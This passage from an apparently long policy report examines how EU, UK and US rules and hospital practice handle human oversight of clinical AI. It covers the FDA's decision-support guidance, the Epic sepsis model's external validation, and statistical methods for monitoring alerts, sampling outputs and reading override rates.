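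Products already on the market get a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first copy of the CT tool in June 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Coordination Group's 2025 guidance treated each copy as a separate product, so it is out of date on this point, as it is on the dates. The new rule might lead a manufacturer to put off a redesign that would make errors easier to catch.

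The law firm Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. This date comes from the rule on older systems, so it probably ends their grace period rather than delaying the start for new products. The deadline would help patients in public hospitals only if those hospitals count as public authorities.

In the meantime, hospitals have a weaker training duty. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. From August 2028, Article 26 will set a higher standard by requiring the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. A hospital that designs its training around Article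 4 alone may have to redo it.

### The proposal to move devices out of the Act

The European Parliament wanted the amending regulation to go much further. In March 2026 it voted by a large majority to move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, as Medical Device Network reported. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B laws, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The Council wanted to keep the requirements of both the Act and the device regulations, and its position prevailed in the deal of 7 May.

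A second attempt was already under way. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would revise the device regulations and change their place in Annex I of the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework, the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent, and notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. The proposal was still before the legislators in May 2026, when both Taylor Wessing and the industry saw it as the next chance to settle the question.

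The industry association MedTech Europe supports the move. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues that device law is already rigorous, and that adding the AI Act's obligations increases paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without making products safer. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, also from MedTech Europe, adds that the AI requirements would remain within device law, where specialised notified bodies would assess them.

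Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) responds to the Parliament's version and argues against the move. The advocacy group warns that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. It doesn't think copying the requirements into device law would make up for the loss. Even a supporter of the move, interviewed by Medical Device Network, expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits.

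MedTech Europe has a fair point that the AI Act and device law overlap on risk management and documentation, although the Act already lets manufacturers combine much of that work. The argument is weaker for oversight, because device law has no close equivalent of Article 14 and mostly regulates manufacturers, not the hospitals that Article 26 covers.

The EU's treatment of machinery shows how the hospital's duties could be dropped. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The EU's list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but not Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the CT tool would still need an override function, but EU law might no longer require the hospital to give a trained person the authority to use it. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping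 Article 26 in force for hospitals whatever happens to the manufacturers' duties.

### Britain

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, although British manufacturers that sell in the EU have to comply with it. Britain has no general AI law with similar duties, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI through device law. The agency has been reforming its rules for software since 2021, and in 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work together on products that fit the existing rules badly. In September 2025 it launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians, a question that Articles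 14 and 26 of the AI Act address. For now, the closest English counterparts to those articles are the NHS clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160.

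## United States rules: when a clinician can check the software's reasoning

In the United States, whether a clinician can check software's reasoning helps determine whether the law treats it as a medical device, while European law adds oversight duties to software that is already a device. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, excludes some clinical decision support from device law. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations. One condition for the exclusion is that the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation. If the software qualifies, the manufacturer doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it, and patients depend on the clinician's review instead of the agency's.

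### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four of these criteria to fall outside device law:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
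- The manufacturer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The hypothetical CT tool cannot qualify for the exemption because it analyses images, however well it explains its alerts. The exemption is relevant to software that works from the patient's chart, such as a program that lists treatments for kidney failure.

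FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final guidance but not binding, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It distinguishes medical information from a pattern partly by how often the data are measured. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, however well it explains those recommendations.

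### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA issued the previous version of the guidance in 2022. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 with a revision that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls incremental.

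The most practical change is for software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software could meet the criterion on recommendations by listing options but not by giving one specific answer, so manufacturers had a reason to add options that no sensible doctor would choose. A single answer still fails the criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a new statute.

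The manufacturer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. If it is wrong, the clinician has a harder job than with a list of options, because they have to think of the right treatment without seeing it on the screen.

The FDA illustrates the limits with pairs of similar products. In the table, the left column shows software that gives a single recommendation and that the agency does not intend to regulate. The right column shows software that is a device and that the agency does intend to regulate.

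| FDA does not intend to enforce device law | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
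| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Several of these pairs differ mainly in how quickly the clinician has to act. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary chart data and comes with a perfect explanation of its output.

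The agency connects this to automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act when the software gives no prompt. It expects both to get worse under time pressure. On 29 January it reissued the guidance with a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages to match the 6 January update.

### What the clinician has to see

For software that isn't urgent, the FDA recommends disclosing:

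- the purpose, the intended user and the intended patients
- the medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the logic or method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing or unexpected data

The developer should put this in plain language and show the most relevant information first. Manufacturers may use another approach if it also lets the clinician review the basis, and some may need usability tests to find out whether it does.

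Two of the FDA's examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, using a database of clinical studies. The doctor can open the full study reports, read a short summary of each study's strength and see which studies best match the patient. The FDA does not consider this program a device. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but the FDA considers it a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

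In a third example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, how varied the training cases were or what most influenced the suggestion. The manufacturer could apparently stop it from being regulated as a device by adding these explanations, even if its suggestions became no more accurate.

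There is a reasonable case for this approach, provided doctors actually check the software's reasoning. Doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator approved, and a doctor who can read the studies behind the chemotherapy program is in a similar position. Full device review of every drug-interaction warning would also be expensive and would probably prevent little harm.

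### Whether anyone reviews the basis

The statute concerns what the manufacturer intends the clinician to be able to do. It sets no minimum for how often clinicians read the basis for the software's recommendations or how many wrong ones they catch.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Clinicians read the basis 20% of the time. They catch 60% of the errors when they read it and 10% when they don't. The share of errors they catch, *d*, is then:

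**d = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20**

and 40 errors remain. If the manufacturer improves the explanation so much that readers catch 80% of errors, *d* rises only to 0.24 and 38 errors remain. If clinicians instead read the original explanation 60% of the time, *d* doubles to 0.40 and 30 errors remain. The FDA's recommendations mostly concern the quality of the explanation, but in this example how often people read it matters much more.

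The Cures Act exemption relies on clinicians reading the information they are given, but ONC's experience suggests that few might. ONC abolished its source attributes, which contained rather similar information, partly because clinicians rarely opened them. However, the attributes described the tool in general and could sit behind a link, whereas the FDA wants facts about the patient in the output itself. Clinicians are more likely to read "kidney function result missing" next to a recommendation than a page about training data.

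Clinicians can also lack time to check a recommendation when the decision isn't time-critical in the FDA's sense. If a family doctor sees 25 patients a day and spends two minutes checking one recommendation for each, the checks add 50 minutes to the day, so the doctor may skip them. A manufacturer that wants to rely on independent review should therefore test it during a normal clinic, with some wrong recommendations mixed in.

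### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can write out reasons for any recommendation, so the independent-review criterion seems easy to meet if the "basis" for a recommendation can mean those written reasons.

If the "basis" of a recommendation means the process that produced it, the model's stated reasons are weak evidence, because they are also generated text and can be fluent and plausible while leaving out whatever determined the answer. If it means the medical grounds, the stated reasons can be useful as long as the clinician can check them. For example, a model might recommend a lower dose because the patient's kidney function is 24 and the drug's label calls for a reduction below 30. The clinician can look up both numbers, and if they are right, it hardly matters how the model arrived at the recommendation.

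This second reading seems better for clinical purposes, but it has a serious gap. If the model recommends penicillin and misses an allergy mentioned in an old letter, every reason it gives may be true, and a clinician who checks each one would still approve a dangerous prescription. The FDA recommends flagging missing data, but a model that missed the letter won't flag it. The manufacturer could reduce this risk with ordinary software that always shows recorded allergies beside a drug recommendation and lists the documents the model received.

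The FDA's other recommendations are also harder to follow when a product uses another company's foundation model. That company might not disclose the training data, in which case the product's manufacturer can describe only its own tests. The agency does allow AI methods. A product has a fairly good claim to the exemption if it selects from a fixed set of guidelines and shows the passage it used, but a poor claim if it gives advice from its general training and adds an explanation afterward.

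Arnold & Porter point out that a chat might begin with general information and become more directive. A product could therefore stop meeting the criteria partway through a conversation.

### The two axes for generative AI

The FDA addressed the risks of generative AI in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which also raised the idea of a master file for foundation models. The paper is not guidance. It covers products that are devices, but Covington notes that it doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

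The FDA suggests rating the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, on the scale that runs from giving information to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports the agency's examples, some of which fit into a small grid:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
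| Gives information or directs action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust basal insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment orders for a stroke |

The insulin advice is "just information", but a patient who follows a wrong dose could be badly hurt.

Lenz compares the axes with the two parts of risk in ISO 14971, because less oversight makes harm more probable and worse consequences make it more severe. The comparison works if everything else is equal, but the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong and how many errors the supervisor catches. If a supervised tool is wrong 5% of the time and the clinician catches 40% of the errors, 3% of its outputs are still wrong after review. An unsupervised tool with a 2% error rate would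 be wrong less often, although it sits higher on the independence axis. The FDA would use the grid to decide how much evidence to require. This is sensible, provided that part of the evidence for a supervised tool concerns the supervisor.

The FDA also considers who receives the output. Patients may be less able than professionals to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists may be less able than specialists. For some measurements, no user can tell whether the result is right. When software advises people on whether to seek care, the FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, so catching every heart attack isn't enough to make software safe if it does so by sending everyone to the emergency department.

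### Why "talk to your doctor" doesn't help

The FDA doesn't think adding advice to see a doctor makes a product less directive. According to Hall Render, the agency may treat an output as more directive when it is more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

Suppose an app tells a patient to take four more units of insulin tonight and to talk to a doctor. The patient can inject the insulin immediately, but talking to a doctor may take a week, so no doctor checks the dose first. If the app withheld the dose until a doctor approved it, the product would ensure that the check took place, which the disclaimer does not.

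### Testing software like a clinician

Generative AI accepts open-ended questions, so a manufacturer can't test every case. The FDA points out that examiners in medical training can't test doctors on every patient they might meet either, so they test a range of skills, and supervisors then watch the doctors in practice. The agency is considering a similar "competency-based" assessment for devices.

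The manufacturer would first run the finished product through large sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Refusing too many reasonable requests would count as a failure. The manufacturer would set the pass marks beforehand. The experts who grade open-ended answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA contemplates that a language model could be one of these graders if it is also independent of both.

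The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

- running the product on past patients' data
- running it live while hiding its output from the people giving care
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- carrying out a prospective study

These methods could show a lot about the product, but most would show little about how well clinicians oversee it. A clinician who never sees the output can't override it, and one whose only task is to grade answers will probably check them more carefully than one with patients waiting. Only a prospective study would normally show how many errors clinicians catch during care, and the FDA says it might not require one in every case. The agency does list automation bias among the things to examine in how the product communicates. That could mean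 checking whether the software sounds too certain, which is useful but doesn't replace counting the errors clinicians miss.

Lenz's more basic objection is that pass marks should follow from the design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a product whose answers vary.

### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

The human role changes again with agentic AI, which can plan and carry out several steps and use other software. One of the ten areas covers whether such a system plans safely, detects when a tool has failed and stops for a person before taking an irreversible action.

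A system that adjusts a patient's medication after a hospital stay might read the chart, find the latest kidney result, calculate a dose, draft a prescription and send it to the pharmacy. The natural checkpoint is just before sending, because a doctor can still discard a draft. If each of the first four steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 8% of drafts contain an error when the doctor sees them (1 − 0.98⁴).

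The doctor may not be able to see the error in a draft prescription, since a dose based on last year's kidney result can look normal. The checkpoint would work better if it showed the result and its date next to the dose. It also has to come early enough, because a prescription is easy to cancel before the pharmacy fills it, harder to cancel once the patient has the drug at home, and useless to cancel after the patient has taken it. The FDA has not proposed separate rules for these systems but asks whether they need additional testing or oversight.

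### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at the time of sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might periodically repeat the original tests, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

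Innolitics, which proposed this trade to the FDA in 2024, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a product in one population, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it helps manufacturers obtain clearance, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for products whose underlying models change every few months.

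Patients are exposed to the software's errors while the evidence accumulates, and monitoring is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose a product holds 200,000 conversations a month and makes a dangerous error in one out of every 1,000, or 200 a month. If clinicians review 500 random conversations, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of these errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to review about 3,000, assuming they recognise the error when they see it. Reviewing complaints and conversations about high-risk drugs first would help. Still, this risk is much easier to justify for advice about poison ivy than for insulin doses.

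Lenz doubts the FDA will do much with it. The agency has offered a similar exchange for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept one. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### The October comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and the advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all responded, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

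In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the idea of two axes but thinks manufacturers and reviewers could place the same product differently. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples to prevent this. It also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. This concern is fair, since adding a few explanations can already change a product's legal status under the decision-support guidance.

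The Chamber does not want the FDA to presume that products for patients are riskier. It wants the agency to consider the whole path from output to treatment, including whether a person reviews the output and how well qualified that person is. This is more precise than a rule based only on who reads the output, but it would treat a qualified reviewer who approves everything the same as one who checks carefully, so the FDA would also need to ask for the reviewer's results.

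The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it could suggest that software has a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The practical difference may be small, since the FDA's ten areas already include many such tasks. The comparison with doctors also worries some lawyers, who question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

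### Laws that require a person to review or decide

Some review duties apply whether or not the software is a device. The broadest federal rule on decision-support tools comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded healthcare. A 2024 regulation requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. These duties took effect in May 2025, and Nonalgorithmic still treated the rule as in force in 2026.

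The rule requires an organisation to examine its tools but doesn't require a clinician to review each output. That makes sense for discrimination, which a clinician may be unable to see in a single case. If a tool slightly underestimates pain in older patients, each estimate could look reasonable, and only a comparison across many patients would reveal the pattern. The end of ONC's source attributes will make examining tools harder, because the attributes included information about a tool's inputs.

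Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they review all records created with it in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The review duty applies to diagnostic use, so it is less clear whether it covers a tool that only writes up a consultation. The statute doesn't specify how carefully a doctor must read a draft.

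California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. Insurers may still use software to approve requests automatically.

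This directs human effort to decisions where an error could deprive a patient of treatment. In the Medicare pilot in Texas, clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which suggests that their review could matter. But California sets no minimum time for a decision. A doctor who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the patient's record and consider it.

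## How hospitals organise monitoring and override

Laws such as California's require a person to review or decide, but they leave hospitals and insurers to organise the work. Before a hospital relies on a new tool, someone has to test it on local patients, choose its settings, and decide who monitors it and when to switch it off. The case of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had already switched on showed why local testing matters.

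### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the most widely used electronic record software in US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

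In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospital stays they found an AUROC of only 0.63. They set the alert threshold at 6, which gave a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. For every 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows:

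| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two out of three patients with sepsis and produced about seven false alerts for every correct one.

Part of the explanation is what Epic trained the model to predict. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way can score well by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried. A later study suggests that this happened, because the model seemed to use cues from tests and treatments that patients had already received (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) notes that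 when the researchers counted only predictions from before treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a fair answer to the complaint about false alerts, although a higher threshold would also miss more patients. It doesn't address the model's low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

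Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and found performance consistent with Michigan's result. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old model, which kept running in the background without alerting anyone, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site, but at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

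The 60% figure also excludes some patients. In the first hour of a visit, the model needs a blood count to produce a reliable score, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan met the definition before the blood count was available. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

### Testing on local patients

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern US, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it, and Dutta and colleagues published the procedure. Staff matched the model's inputs to the group's records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. Then they ran it silently on every adult patient in nine hospitals from March to August 2024.

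The researchers compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 visits. They calculated accuracy separately by sex, race, ethnicity, type of admission and type of hospital, and recalculated it every week to check for drift, and found none. They also repeated the test that the first version had failed, counting only scores from before clinicians acted. The AUROC stayed high when the cutoff was the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when it was the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

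The most awkward finding concerned the definition of sepsis. There are several in common use, and the researchers tried three:

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and the scores were the same each time, so a hospital should choose its definition before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look best.

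How clinicians respond to the alerts, and whether the alerts help patients, are questions for trials.

### Choosing the threshold

At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best statistical balance between sensitivity and specificity. It would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it would also have flagged 21% of all visits, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals. About 29 of them had sepsis. If the hospitals had only enough nurses to assess 100 flagged patients a day, they would need a higher threshold.

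Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold.

Because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, one patient can set off many alerts. At Michigan's threshold, staff would have had to evaluate 69 high scores for each one that came in the four hours before sepsis. The researchers simulated a rule that silences further alerts on a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them more accurate. Under it, a patient who seemed fine when the nurse checked but got worse three hours later would not trigger a new alert.

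### Naming and training the overseers

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on how hospitals should oversee AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements: governance structures, patient privacy, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The recommendations are high-level but include having policies for local validation and monitoring, according to 24x7.

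In June 2026, the Coalition published more detailed playbooks on topics such as oversight committees, risk assessment and outside vendors, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reported. The certification covers how a hospital governs AI, not the individual products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a poor sepsis model, although it should have a process for detecting this.

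In a 2024 federal survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI (software that estimates risks or classifies patients) held more than one body accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The most common were a dedicated AI committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. This works if the bodies have different jobs, but if all four simply "evaluate the AI", each may assume that another is checking the monthly figures. For the CT tool, the hospital should at least name one person who receives the figures and one person on every shift who can switch the tool off.

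Radiologists could also practise on scans from the silent run, including the bleeds the tool missed, and learn how often its alerts are correct at their own hospital. The hospital could then start using the tool on weekday mornings, when a second radiologist is in the building, and extend it to nights after a few weeks.

### What to log, and when the truth arrives

To investigate an error, staff need a record of what the software produced and when, which version and threshold it used, who opened the result, and what that person did. They also need to know the correct diagnosis, which is often established late. The radiologist's report on a head CT may be ready within an hour, but a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed might be discovered only when the patient returns days later. A cancer missed at screening can take years to discover.

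A sepsis alert may also affect whether a patient is counted as having sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient has a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can cause a doubtful case to be counted as a correct prediction, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treated isn't counted. This makes the model look better than it is. Sepsis rates at the four health systems didn't change after the new model went live, which suggests that the effect there was small.

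A hospital can therefore check the alert rate every day, but usually has to wait before it can check accuracy.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time, with two limits that mark its ordinary variation, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for a cause.

The spring of 2020 provides a good example. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first model before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case:

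| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 8 weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0 |
| First week of Covid-19 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |

Limits calculated from the eight earlier weeks run from 7.7 to 10.3 alerts per 100 patients, so a chart of the alert rate would have given a signal in the second week. For the number of alerts a day, the limits are 794 and 1,047. A chart of that number would have stayed quiet until the fourth week, because hospitals were emptying while the remaining patients got sicker. It is therefore better to chart the rate. (A single hospital would have wider limits than 24 hospitals together, and might have noticed later.)

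A signal doesn't mean the model is wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the average patient really was sicker. But nurses still had 43% more alerts to deal with than three weeks before the first case.

Charts of accuracy are slower. The CT tool normally misses about four bleeds a month, and the hospital has to decide how many should count as a signal:

| Signal | False alarms while sensitivity is still 90% | Average time to notice a fall to 80% |
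|---|---|---|
| 8 or more missed bleeds in a month | About one every 16 months | 1.7 months |
| 11 or more | About one every 22 years | 4.6 months |

With the higher threshold, the tool would miss about 19 extra bleeds before anyone noticed, compared with about 7 with the lower one. A sensible compromise might be to investigate at 8 and suspend the tool at 11. These figures assume that every missed bleed is discovered in the month it happens, so real delays would be longer.

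### How many cases to review

Staff can find errors sooner by rechecking a random sample of cases. Take the feature that drafts radiology reports and leaves out an important finding in 2% of them. The chance that a random draft has no omission is 0.98, and the chance that *n* drafts all have none is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, the hospital has to bring this down to 0.05:

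**n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3**

so it needs to review 149 drafts. At five minutes each, that takes about 12 hours. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is three divided by the error rate.

If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 149 drafts, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. This assumes they recognise every omission. If they notice only half, they need 299 drafts for the same confidence. If they find one error, they still can't reliably estimate how many there are.

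For the CT tool, the hospital should sample the scans without an alert separately, because the missed bleeds are all among them. Only 0.57% of those scans contain a bleed, so the hospital would have to recheck 526 of them.

### Why override rates are ambiguous

Hospitals can count overrides immediately, without waiting for a diagnosis, so it is tempting to use them as a measure of quality. Suppose two hospitals use different software to draft reports, and in both of them radiologists change 20 out of 1,000 drafts:

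| Per 1,000 drafts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts that radiologists correct | 18 | 20 |
| Correct drafts that radiologists spoil | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 80 |

Two hospitals can have the same override rate even if one has good software and careful reviewers and the other has poor software and reviewers who let most errors through.

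An audit of accepted drafts would distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B. In a random sample of 149 drafts at each, Hospital B should find about 12 errors and Hospital A probably none. Auditors should read the scan before they see the AI's draft, or they may miss the same things as the first reader.

A high override rate is also ambiguous. It could mean the software is often wrong or staff are rejecting good advice. A sudden change is easier to use. If radiologists overrode 2% of drafts last month and 6% this month, the software, the patients or the radiologists have changed, and the hospital should find out which.

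### Comparing results with other hospitals

A hospital that scans 1,000 heads a year would expect the CT tool to miss about 5 bleeds. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 80%, it would miss about 10, and the hospital could take years to notice. Pooling data with other hospitals helps it notice sooner.

The American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, launched a registry called Assess-AI for monitoring AI in use. According to American College of Radiology (2024), it collects AI results along with patient demographics, details of the scan and information from the radiologist's report, and lets a department compare itself with others that use the same or similar products. This could help a department trace a decline in an AI product's performance to a new scanner or scanning protocol. Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical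 algorithms* gives both changes as reasons to monitor.

The College also runs ARCH-AI, which recognises departments that meet criteria including a governance group, an inventory of algorithms, documented training and performance monitoring, according to Healthcare IT News' *ACR unveils new AI quality assurance program for radiology practices*. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. In 2026 the College approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, covering implementation, monitoring and governance, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*.

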